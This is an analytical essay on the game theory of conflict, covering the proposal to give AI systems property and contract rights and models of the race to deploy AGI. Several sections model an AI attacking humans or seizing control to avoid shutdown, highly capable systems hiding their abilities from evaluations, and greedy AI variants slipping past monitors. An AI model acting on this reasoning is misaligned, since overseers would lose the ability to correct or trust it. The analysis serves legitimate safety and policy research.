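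If property is secure, each side gets 100 a round from peace, which is worth 1,000 at the same discount factor. War is then the worse choice however patient the sides are, because each side loses 70 in the first round and gains nothing on average afterwards. If only half of the output is protected and the payoffs from war are unchanged, each side gets 75 a round from peace, and war is better once δ exceeds 0.64. Protecting 80 percent raises the threshold to 0.86. An institution could therefore cut arming by four fifths and still not stop a patient side from attacking.

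The rivals would both gain by agreeing to disarm, but in these models they can bargain only over what they have today and cannot write a binding contract about how much each will arm in future. Under this assumption, McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, found that war becomes more likely when the sides value the future more and when fighting destroys less. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that waste also rises with the rate at which resources could grow. In the example, a side with a discount factor of 0.25 prefers armed peace, but if every payoff grows by 20 percent a round, it attacks because it values the future as though the factor were 0.30. If AI made economies grow much faster, it would strengthen this motive to attack.

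The result depends heavily on victory being final. A winner who must prepare for the next rival saves much less, and the victors of the Second World War were soon arming against each other. The average of 100 a round also comes from an even chance of 200 or nothing, so leaders who dread elimination more than they want to double their wealth would need better odds to attack.

### Who restrains the enforcer

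Giving someone enough power to protect property from others also gives them enough power to seize it. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets therefore need a government that has credibly limited its own ability to confiscate wealth.

Suppose farmers can grow a crop worth 100 in open fields or one worth 40 that they can hide. A ruler promises to take only 30 of the open-field crop. If the ruler kept the promise, both sides would gain, since the farmers would keep 70 instead of 40 and the ruler would get 30. But once the crop has grown, the ruler can take all of it. The farmers foresee this and grow the crop they can hide, so the ruler gets nothing.

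According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will find an efficient arrangement whoever starts out with the rights. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 article *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* explains why this reasoning fails for political power. Farmers could offer a ruler a share of their output in return for not confiscating the rest, but no court can enforce the deal against the ruler. If the ruler gives up the power to confiscate, the farmers may later have no reason to keep paying. An experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the main prediction, since participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves.

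A ruler who expects to stay in power might keep the promise out of self-interest. The economist Mancur Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit, unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything and leaves. In the example, taking 30 every year is worth at least as much as taking 100 once if the ruler's discount factor is 0.7 or more. A ruler who sees a 40 percent chance of being overthrown each year has a discount factor of at most 0.6, even with unlimited patience.

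Skaperdas and Vaidya doubt that long-lived autocrats would solve the problem of predation. The wealth that comes with office attracts challengers, which shortens the ruler's time horizon. Economic development can also threaten the ruler, since rebels can use new roads to reach the capital. When the president of Rwanda faced that danger, President Mobutu of Zaire reportedly reminded him, "I told you not to build any roads". A king also cannot bind his heir. In one review of twentieth-century dictatorships that they cite, the rulers who hoped to found dynasties, and so had the longest horizons, were the most predatory.

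Their preferred remedy is to divide power. When a parliament must approve taxes and independent judges decide disputes, no one person can cancel everybody's property rights. Weingast stresses federalism, which he credits with protecting markets in England and the United States. If regional governments make most economic rules, a government that confiscates wealth will drive businesses to neighbouring regions. Such arrangements take time to build. By one account that Skaperdas and Vaidya cite, England needed almost the whole seventeenth century to develop even the beginnings of an effective parliamentary check on the Crown.

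Rival great powers would face a harsher form of this difficulty if they created an authority strong enough to punish either of them. Each would have to fear both the authority itself and its capture by the other. Existing outside powers have their own interests too. Skaperdas and Vaidya report mixed results from foreign interventions in civil conflicts, including American military aid to Colombia that appears to have strengthened non-state armed groups.

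### Reputation as an enforcer

People who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep agreements without a central power. The best-known example in economics is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo could save a voyage by hiring an agent in Sicily, but the agent might report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the merchants solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired only one another as agents, shared news about everyone's conduct and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

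Suppose an agent can gain 50 by cheating, while honest work earns him 10 more per round than his next-best occupation. With a discount factor of 0.9, those extra future earnings are worth 90. If every merchant would shun him for cheating, he would lose more than he gained, so he would stay honest. Now suppose only the merchant he cheated would drop him, and he had a 60 percent chance of finding an equally good post at once. His expected loss would be only 36, so he would cheat.

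In Greif's model, merchants in the coalition boycott an agent who cheated another member because he would be more expensive to hire than an agent with a clean record. Since other merchants refuse to hire him, he has less to lose by cheating again, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. The mechanism also requires that news of cheating reach the whole group quickly and accurately.

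Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reexamined the traders' surviving letters and argued that no such coalition had existed. They found merchants drawing up formal partnerships, going to Jewish courts and Muslim judges, and doing business with outsiders. In some disputes the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders relied on networks of trusted associates, but say they used the law as well. Greif rejected their reading in a reply the same year. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the Maghribis used reputation to supplement courts, so their example is much less useful to rivals who have no court.

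Whalers are a closer example of rivals without a court. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) studied how they decided who owned a whale that one ship had struck and another had caught. A single whale could be worth over $2,000 when an American family earned perhaps $700 a year. No government or trade association seems to have written the rules. Off Greenland, where whalers hunted slow right whales, a whale belonged to a boat for as long as a line connected the two. Sperm whales dive deep and break lines, so crews that hunted them tended to give the whale to the crew that harpooned it first, as long as that crew kept chasing it.

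Both rules rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and were clear enough to prevent most arguments. For more than a century, American whalers hardly ever went to court over who owned a whale. Ellickson attributes this to their close ties. The captains came from a few small ports, visited each other's ships at sea and knew that gossip about misconduct would follow them home. He admits that explanations made after the fact risk being too neat.

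The system weakened when the industry declined. All five reported American cases about the ownership of whales at sea came from the Sea of Okhotsk fishery, and nearly all concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862. In two of them, both sides came from the same port, New Bedford. Ellickson suggests that some whalers saw their last voyages coming and stopped caring what the others thought. Reputation would be an even weaker deterrent to a first strike that left the attacker with no further need of partners, whereas a captain who stole a whale gained only one whale and would meet the other captains again.

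The whalers' rules did not benefit people outside the group or protect the whales. The crews cooperated so well over each catch that they emptied one fishery after another, and they never agreed on quotas. Ellickson thinks the New Englanders may have profited from this depletion because it left fewer whales for future competitors. AI developers could likewise adopt rules that settle their own disputes but leave the public exposed to the risks of what they build.

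## The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems private law rights, which are the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Corporations already hold all three, though they are not human and have goals of their own. The whalers kept their rules because they expected to keep dealing with one another, and these rights are meant to give people and AI systems the same reason for restraint, backed by courts. The argument assumes only that AI systems pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

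The proposal concerns AI systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. It excludes much weaker systems because people can simply switch them off, and much stronger ones because people may pose no threat to them.

### The game without rights

In the model, people and AI systems are two players, and each can ignore or attack the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Neither side has reason to launch only a partial attack, since a rival that survives could strike back. The first number in each cell is people's payoff.

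| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People ignore AI** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **People attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1000 each, although both could have had 3000.

Billions of people can be modeled as a single player because of the law. An AI company owns its system and may delete it at any time. If the system resisted, the police and eventually the army would back the company. Only the company benefits from replacing the system with a better one, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

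Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation could be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so their choice of game is an assumption, and it is important to their argument that rights are unlikely to make things worse.

### Threats and a right not to be deleted

Courts normally deter attacks by threatening a penalty. In this table, a penalty of more than 2000 on a lone attacker would work if someone could enforce it, because attacking a peaceful rival would then have a lower payoff than leaving it alone. But a lone attacker has already won, so nobody is left to enforce the penalty. An AI that attacks and loses faces only the shutdown it expected anyway.

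Writers who care about the welfare of AI systems often suggest a right not to be deleted. To model this, Salib and Goldstein let people choose between ignoring the AI and exploiting it, which means making it work almost entirely for human ends. The AI can obey or attack. If the right adds 1500 to an obedient AI's payoff and subtracts the same amount from people's, exploitation gives people 3500 and the AI 1500. The AI obeys because attacking would bring it only 1000, and people keep exploiting it because ignoring it would bring them only 3000. People are safe only while they exploit the AI, because if they ignored it out of kindness, it could get 5000 by attacking.

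This peace is also fragile. The right must be worth more than 1000 to the AI, or the AI will rebel. It must also leave people with more than 3000, or they will prefer to ignore the AI. Both conditions can hold only if a lone attack in the original table has a payoff above 4000. When Salib and Goldstein lower that payoff from 5000 to 3999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right produces peace.

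Even at 5000, the AI has to believe that the right will last. People lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so they would benefit from repealing it. If AI systems are also growing stronger, people have a preventive reason to act while they still can.

### Many small trades

A contract not to attack fails because no court would survive the attack to enforce it. The proposal therefore relies on contracts small enough for a court to enforce.

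Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers to pay 3. If both keep their word, each ends up with 3. Without a court, either could get 5 by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing in return, so they do not trade and each stays at 1. If a court makes whoever breaks the deal pay damages, and both sides bear some legal costs, a breach leaves each with 2, so both do better by keeping the deal.

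An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Under present law, the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, and the AI's owner could confiscate it, forbid the deal or threaten to delete the AI.

Contract rights need support from property rights and the right to sue for harm. Property rights let an AI keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent until foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. The right to sue for harm protects the AI when it bargains, because an offer from someone who is free to destroy you is closer to extortion than to a bargain. AI systems would also need fair procedures in court.

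In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that reputation alone could support small repeated trades. Salib replied that reputation works best on top of law, because an AI can hardly build up a business if its owner may legally take its money. He also thought that informal rules like those Ellickson described suit small, close communities better than an economy of strangers.

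With these rights in place, people and AI systems can now choose in every round to trade or attack. If they trade, each side gains 3 and they meet again, but an attack by either side ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has gained 5001, more than it would have gained from a lone attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would rather trade, and they cite studies that link trade with less violence.

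### Testing the arithmetic

That total leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally only increase the number of rounds required. Their claim is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. If δ is 0.999, that comes to 3000, so no number of rounds can reach 5000. Trade beats attack only if δ is above 0.9994. Since δ can also stand for the probability of another round, attack is the better choice if the chance that trade will end is more than 0.06 percent per round.

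How strict this is depends on the length of a round. In the interview with Filan, Salib imagined the two sides choosing again every day. A daily risk of 0.06 percent adds up to about 20 percent a year, and trade might well be safer than that. We should therefore compare a year's trade with the prize for attacking. If trade has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, a year of it must be worth more than 250, which is 5 percent of 5000.

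The two sides may still fight when trade is worth more than 5000, because the game is then a stag hunt. If C is the total value of lasting trade and p is the probability that the other side attacks at once, trading is worth C(1 − p) and attacking is worth 5000(1 − p) + 1000p. Trading is therefore the better choice only when p is below (C − 5000)/(C − 4000).

| Value of lasting trade | Break-even belief | Chance per round of trade ending that gives this value |
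|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 6000 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 94% | 0.015% |

When C is 5001, a side will attack if it sees even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked. For a side that has no idea what its rival will do, trade is the safer choice only if C is above 6000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade would be so large that the standard tests for choosing between two equilibria favour trade. One of those tests, risk dominance, favours the choice with the higher expected payoff when the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. In the worked example in their appendix, each side gets 12 if both trade and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. They call trade the risk-dominant outcome, but trading and attacking both have an expected payoff of 6 at even odds, so the test favours neither.

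They do acknowledge that law would still have a role in a stag hunt. Some scholars think that law only reflects bargains the parties would have reached anyway. But even if rights changed no payoffs, publicly granting them would show AI systems that people understood the value of trade and intended to trade.

Another of the model's assumptions makes attacking look less profitable than it probably would be. An attack sets each side's total to the figure in the table, regardless of what that side earned earlier, so a side that had earned 6000 from trade would drop to 5000 by winning a war. A real winner would presumably keep much of its earlier income, and then only the prospect of losing future trade could deter it from attacking.

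The result in the appendix example depends on whether attackers keep what they have earned. Trade adds 4 in each of three rounds, for a total of 12, more than the 10 from attacking a peaceful rival. But if attackers keep their earnings, a side in the third round can add 10 by attacking a peaceful rival and only 4 by trading, so both sides attack. Expecting this, they have no reason to keep the peace in the second round or, by the same logic, in the first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the peaceful result generally requires a game with no fixed last round.

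### If victory keeps paying

In this model, an attacker receives a one-time gain, while trade produces gains forever, so a player that puts more weight on the future has more reason to keep the peace. But a winner could put the captured resources to use, and its gains would then continue too.

Suppose an AI would lose 1000 in winning a war against humans and then gain 4 a round, compared with 3 a round from trade. With a discount factor of δ, attack is worth 4/(1 − δ) − 1000 and trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), so attack is better once δ exceeds 0.999. A more patient AI therefore has more reason to attack, as did more patient states when eliminating a rival would let them save on arms. If the loss of human work left the AI with only 2 a round, trade would be better at every discount factor. The case for rights therefore depends less on how long trade lasts than on whether an AI earns more each round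 by trading with people than it would by using all their resources itself.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI whose gains from victory continue after it wins. The AI earns one unit a round but may be shut down in any round. It can permanently remove that risk by taking control, which always succeeds but has a one-off cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per round, staying under human control is worth 50.25 units and taking over is worth 99 before the cost, so the AI does better by taking over if the cost is below 48.75 units. For a less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown, that threshold falls to 3.74 units. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not take over even if the cost were zero.

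Two changes to the first example suggest what institutions could do. If takeover cost nothing, the AI would have to earn almost twice as much per round in peace as after victory to make up for the 1 percent risk of shutdown, and trade would have to supply the extra income. Alternatively, if a believable legal protection cut the risk to 0.1 percent, the AI would fight only if takeover cost less than about 8 rounds of income. A right not to be deleted helps more here than in Salib and Goldstein's model, but it would still be hard to make believable.

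Saklakov also modeled how people would respond. If the AI loses nothing by trying to take over, people who know this will try to shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. This model is pessimistic because it assumes that takeover always succeeds.

### Whether people will have anything to sell

If AI systems can do every job better than people, it is not obvious why the systems would trade with people. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better at some tasks for longer than many think, such as delicate physical work or work for which training data is scarce. Once AI systems are better at every task, Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least.

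In the paper's example, Alice, a lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because doing the job herself would cost $500 in lost fees. Likewise, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could maintain them better, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes. The economics writer Noah Smith had already made a similar argument about human jobs.

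The principle works only if people do not need the resource the AI is short of. An AI short of chips gains by hiring people, because they can live without chips. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage by building fusion plants.

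Comparative advantage also doesn't show that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from attacking them. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, but if she could take Betty's house without punishment, that saving would give her little reason not to. Trade can prevent an attack only if human work is worth more to the AI than the land, energy and materials that people use. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives the example of American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

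Wages are another problem. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely rich, since an AI that values its chips highly would pay well for their upkeep. Mohseni finds that such high pay requires a seller who cannot be undercut. If the AI can buy the same service from several identical groups of people, they bid the price down until each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Competition among AI systems for human partners pushes the price up, but never above what human cooperation adds to the AI systems' output.

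### Wealth, copies and a later attack

AI systems that can earn and save might come to own most of the world's wealth. Salib and Goldstein argue that wealth alone would not make them attack, because they would still compare the value of war with that of trade. An AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to ignore the costs of war, since people facing defeat could destroy what it hoped to seize.

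If AI systems became very wealthy, people might also be tempted to take their property, and a legislature in which AI systems had no vote could tax it away. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They observe that few governments tax foreign companies or non-citizens so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because doing so would end a profitable trade. This comparison gets weaker as AI wealth grows, because confiscation would then bring in more relative to a year's trade.

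Copying could upset the balance faster. People take years to raise a child, but an AI can duplicate itself at once, and copies that acted together could soon outnumber humanity. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems a right to reproduce. They would also deny them a right to improve themselves or to have full privacy, which an AI could use to hide new abilities. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) disagrees about self-improvement, arguing that controlling AI systems by threat drives them to deceive. She would let them change their own weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, while protecting them from changes by anyone else. That would remove one of the main ways people could limit AI systems' growth.

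The private law rights would come with duties. Salib and Goldstein suggest barring AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or investing in political influence. AI systems might also have to keep records of how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Such duties become enforceable only once an AI owns something a court can take away. Ordinary damages would be too low, because an AI that secretly gained power might not yet have harmed anyone. The penalty should instead reflect how much the breach helped the AI towards becoming ungovernable.

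Mohseni calculated how strict enforcement must be when AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose well-behaved variants leave a quarter of their resources to people. A greedy variant that leaves nothing will spread unless the chance of catching it, multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the authorities confiscate, is at least a quarter. If monitors catch half of the offenders, the authorities must confiscate at least half of those offenders' resources. Monitoring gets worse if the monitors are AI systems and greedy variants spread among them.

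Rights might also just postpone an attack until it was certain to succeed. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it neither feared people nor gained from trading with them. They reply that such an AI would attack at once if it had no rights, so granting rights cannot make war more likely and can only delay it and make it more destructive.

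The reply is weaker if war would not be certain without rights. Suppose people would win an immediate war half the time. If war is certain without rights, the risk of defeat is 50 percent, and rights reduce it as long as the chance of a later, unbeatable attack is below 50 percent. If the chance of war without rights is only 20 percent, the risk of defeat is 10 percent, and rights help only if the chance of a later, unbeatable attack is below 10 percent.

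People could also preserve the balance by keeping the ability to harm AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, which would still make war risky for an AI. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would hurt AI systems badly and people much less, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

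### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems these rights before the first moderately powerful system arrives, and preferably as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them. Some AI systems still make foolish bargains. For example, a customer talked one company's chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children can make similar mistakes.

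If people granted AI systems these rights early, they would have to pay for work that they could have taken for free. Salib and Goldstein see this cost as an advantage, because a promise made to systems too weak to enforce it is better evidence of good faith than one made under threat. In a stag hunt, such evidence can determine whether the two sides cooperate.

Early rights could be hard to take back once AI systems had become part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this would matter in an emergency. They expect that if AI systems tried and failed to overthrow humanity, people would unite and override the rights. That is reassuring for people, but it makes the promise of rights less valuable to an AI. A peaceful system might lose everything because another system attacked, and even a very small chance in each round that trade will end can make attacking the better choice.

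### Why the two sides might miss a bargain

Besides trading, people and AI systems could settle a dispute by dividing what they have. Salib and Goldstein adapt an example from the economist Christopher Blattman. If war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 percent from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 percent is better for both than fighting.

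In a separate article, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein asked why humans and AI might fight anyway. According to Mohseni, Goldstein argues that the two standard obstacles to a bargain, poor information and commitment problems, are unusually likely between humans and AI.

In the same example, if both sides believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent from war. Together they demand 112 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Better tests of AI capabilities might correct such estimates. But Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, and hiding ability is easy, every highly capable system will hide it, whether or not its goals match human ones. People then learn nothing from the tests, and can't infer bad intentions from evidence that a system is hiding its ability.

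Even if both sides know the odds, people may prefer to fight now if they expect the AI to grow stronger. If its chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 percent, the share of resources that people could secure by fighting will fall from 40 percent to 8. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights avoid this problem because trade makes both sides richer. Trade does help, but if victory today would bring only today's resources, the total would have to grow fivefold before 8 percent of it was worth as much as 40 percent is now. AI power could rise too quickly for trade to make up the difference. Mohseni recommends that, while people can still halt development, they build devices that bind AI systems to future terms, because any later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

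### Peace on worse terms than before AI

A bargain can prevent war and still leave people poorer than they were before AI. Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, but Mohseni compares it with life before AI and asks what would keep people at least as well off as they were then if the AI did not care about them.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need only a quarter of the world's resources to live as well as before. Let the AI's independence be the fraction of its full output it could still produce if people got nothing and stopped cooperating. An AI with an independence of 0.6 depends on human cooperation for the other 40 percent of its output, so it would give up to 40 percent of resources to keep that cooperation. At an independence of 0.8, it would give up at most 20 percent, which is less than the 25 percent people need. Trade alone can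 therefore keep people as well off as before only while independence is below 0.75.

Beyond that point, people also need a threat. The damage they could do if bargaining failed, measured as a fraction of the AI's full output, has to make up the difference. The figures below assume that people could keep working on a quarter of all resources or less.

| AI independence | Most the AI would give up for human cooperation | Share of AI output that people must be able to destroy |
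|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | None |
| 0.8 | 20% | Over 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | Over 15% |
| 1 | Nothing | Over 25% |

Once the AI is fully independent, people must be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. The emergency system against chip production would count towards this, but only if the damage it could do grew with the AI's output. If that damage stayed fixed, a system that could destroy 30 percent of today's output could destroy only 3 percent of an output ten times as large.

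These thresholds show which bargains are possible, but not which one the parties will reach. An AI that depends completely on people but has all the bargaining power will give them only enough resources to keep them working. Suppose that takes 10 percent of resources, and people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if bargaining broke down. They would accept the 10 percent, which under Mohseni's formula would leave them with about 52 percent of their pre-AI welfare.

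Mohseni argues that contract and property rights cannot solve this by themselves, because the gains from trade that support them disappear as the AI becomes independent. Laws that still bound the AI after that would protect people, but someone would have to enforce them. Enforcement would come either from another AI, whose own concern for people would then matter, or from a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

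How much an independent AI would have to care about people depends on its goals. If it can always use more resources, and its uses for them grow faster than human needs shrink, the required concern approaches perfect alignment. If it wants only a limited amount, or human productivity grows as fast as AI capability, less concern is enough. Mohseni also accepts that an AI with no use for what people have could leave them alone, and they would then lose nothing.

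This argument depends on AI systems becoming independent of people, which may not happen if new kinds of human work keep appearing. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both how capable the systems are and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still comes from people.

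## Models of the race to deploy advanced AI first

In the race to deploy advanced AI, striking first means releasing early, and a failure may harm rivals as much as the side that caused it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, each team decides how carefully to work. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Teams take less care when they are hostile to each other. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the model also shows that teams may take less care when they know too much about each other's progress. The model assumes that each team chooses its level of care only once and that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. The newer models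 drop one or both assumptions.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers might not slow down even if a mistake could ruin everyone, themselves included. In the model, two players race to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy pays a cost and wins a prize if the system works. If it fails, both suffer the same catastrophe.

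In a simplified case with invented numbers, the prize is worth 100 and the side that waits gets none of it. Deployment succeeds with probability 0.2 and otherwise causes a catastrophe. Deploying lowers a side's payoff by 5, and a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 500. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, deploying first is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 500 − 5 = −385, while waiting is worth −0.8 × 500 = −400, so a side does better by deploying. If the catastrophe lowers payoffs by 5,000 instead, the two figures are −3,985 and −4,000, and deploying is still better by 15. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because the expected loss from it is the same whether the side deploys or waits.

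Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which a side deploys even though it expects a net loss. In the example, leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 5/0.2 = 25, but leading has a positive expected value only above (5 + 400)/0.2 = 2,025. If the rival's losses are counted too, deployment is worthwhile only above (5 + 800)/0.2 = 4,025.

The chance of success rises with time spent on safety research, though each extra year adds less. Suppose the prize stays at 100 and one year of research gives a 20 percent chance of success. Two racing sides would each be ready to deploy after about three months, once the chance passed 5 percent. A developer with no rival would wait about eight years, until the chance reached 84 percent, and someone choosing for both sides would wait eleven years, until it reached 91 percent.

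If a developer thinks it is safer than its rival, the loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out and instead adds to the pressure to deploy. If the rival's chance of success is only 10 percent, waiting is worth −450 and deploying −385, so deploying is better by 65. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 1,000 widens the gap to 115. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified taking part in the race partly by the danger of leaving it to others. Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The disaster would make developers fear a catastrophe more, and those who trusted only themselves to avoid one would hurry to deploy.

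### If the rival might wait

Tan's equations give the payoffs of the side that deploys and the side that follows, but don't cover the case in which nobody deploys. If both sides get 0 in that case, a side that deploys while its rival waits goes from 0 to −385, so the catastrophe makes mutual waiting stable. A side that is unsure of its rival should deploy only if it thinks the probability that the rival will deploy is above 385/400, or about 96 percent. With a catastrophic loss of 5,000, that threshold rises to 99.6 percent.

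The same gap affects Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* summarizes the comparison by saying that mutual destruction deterred nuclear powers but is just a background condition in a race for AGI. In Tan's nuclear formula, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the severity of the catastrophe. However, the formula assumes that a side survives if it waits, which requires its rival to hold back. The same formula gave 2,025 above, and it would also apply to AGI if the rival were willing to wait.

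*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes the case where both sides hold back. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk, and one of them is certain to build AGI. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it and 20 to the other, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Accelerating then raises that country's expected payoff by 20, a quarter of the 80-point difference, before subtracting the shared loss.

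| Country A's pace | Country B's pace | A's payoff if the shared cost is 10 | A's payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, A does better by accelerating no matter what B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, it is a stag hunt. Mutual caution is stable, and A should accelerate only if it thinks the probability that B will accelerate is more than one third. In general, restraint can be stable when the shared cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating first.

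The shared cost cancels out in this table too, as it does in Tan's model. If B accelerates, A gains 20 by doing the same, whether the shared cost is 10 or 30. The two results are therefore compatible. Abraham and colleagues ask whether a peaceful equilibrium exists, and Tan asks what a side should do when it expects the equilibrium in which both accelerate. Tan similarly says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins and his own describes a race already under way. But a race that has begun can still be a stag hunt, in which credible evidence that the rival will stop would make stopping the best reply.

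That evidence is harder to get when there are many rivals. In Tan's case, if five rivals each have an independent 50 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one will is 97 percent, which is just enough for a side to rush.

### Making the deployer pay or share

An institution could also change the payoffs so that a side prefers to wait even when it is sure the rival will deploy. In the simplified case, it has to remove an advantage of 15 from deploying. A liability of 18.75 for system failure would do this, since a side that deploys would pay it 80 percent of the time, for an expected cost of 15. With any larger liability, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

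Guaranteeing the side that waits a share of the prize can also remove the incentive to rush. Leaving aside the catastrophe, a side guaranteed 37.5 percent expects 7.5 from the other's successful deployment. The deployer expects 12.5 less the cost of 5, which is also 7.5. If the guaranteed share is larger, neither side has a reason to rush. The two remedies can be combined, since a guaranteed share of 25 percent lowers the necessary liability from 18.75 to 6.25.

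Tan's own thresholds are much higher because Tan wants each side to hold back at every prize up to 4,025, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two sides together. Tan would set the liability at twice the cost of the catastrophe to one side, which is 1,000 in this example. The share would be the expected catastrophe loss to one side divided by the sum of the deployment cost and twice that loss, which is 400/(5 + 800), or about 49.7 percent. The smaller remedies are enough only for a prize of 100. If the prize were 1,000, the liability would have to exceed 243.75 or the share would have to exceed 48.75 percent.

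A liability of 500, half of Tan's figure, would be enough to stop a deployer from going ahead whenever it expected to lose even without the liability. The other 500 makes the deployer account for its rival's losses as well. Tan would set the prize share even higher than the formula requires, because nobody knows the true risk, and the benefits lost through delay are finite while the harm from deploying too early may be infinite.

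Tan acknowledges that no company or state could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller liability would still make rushing less attractive, and the full amount might be affordable for survivable disasters. After an existential catastrophe, however, nobody would be left to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. Those that deploy without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit, even if nothing went wrong. Because that loss would be certain, a deposit of just over 15 would be enough in the simplified case.

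Tan argues that such a deposit would also reduce the risk of the worst disasters, because the same faults cause small and large failures and a developer cannot tell in advance which kind it will have. The argument depends on certifiers being able to find those faults.

A government could require deposits from companies in its own territory, but it could not easily impose them on a rival state. A developer that expects total dominance might also accept losing the deposit, so Tan combines liability with prize-sharing. By prize-sharing he means a "windfall clause", which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 to spread the profits of advanced AI. Tan treats it as a treaty that redistributes the gains after one side has won.

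That treaty has the same commitment problem as the ruler's promise to the farmers, because a winner that completely dominates the loser could refuse to share. A share delivered in advance would depend less on the winner's goodwill. Similarly, an article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China should cooperate so that both obtain transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power.

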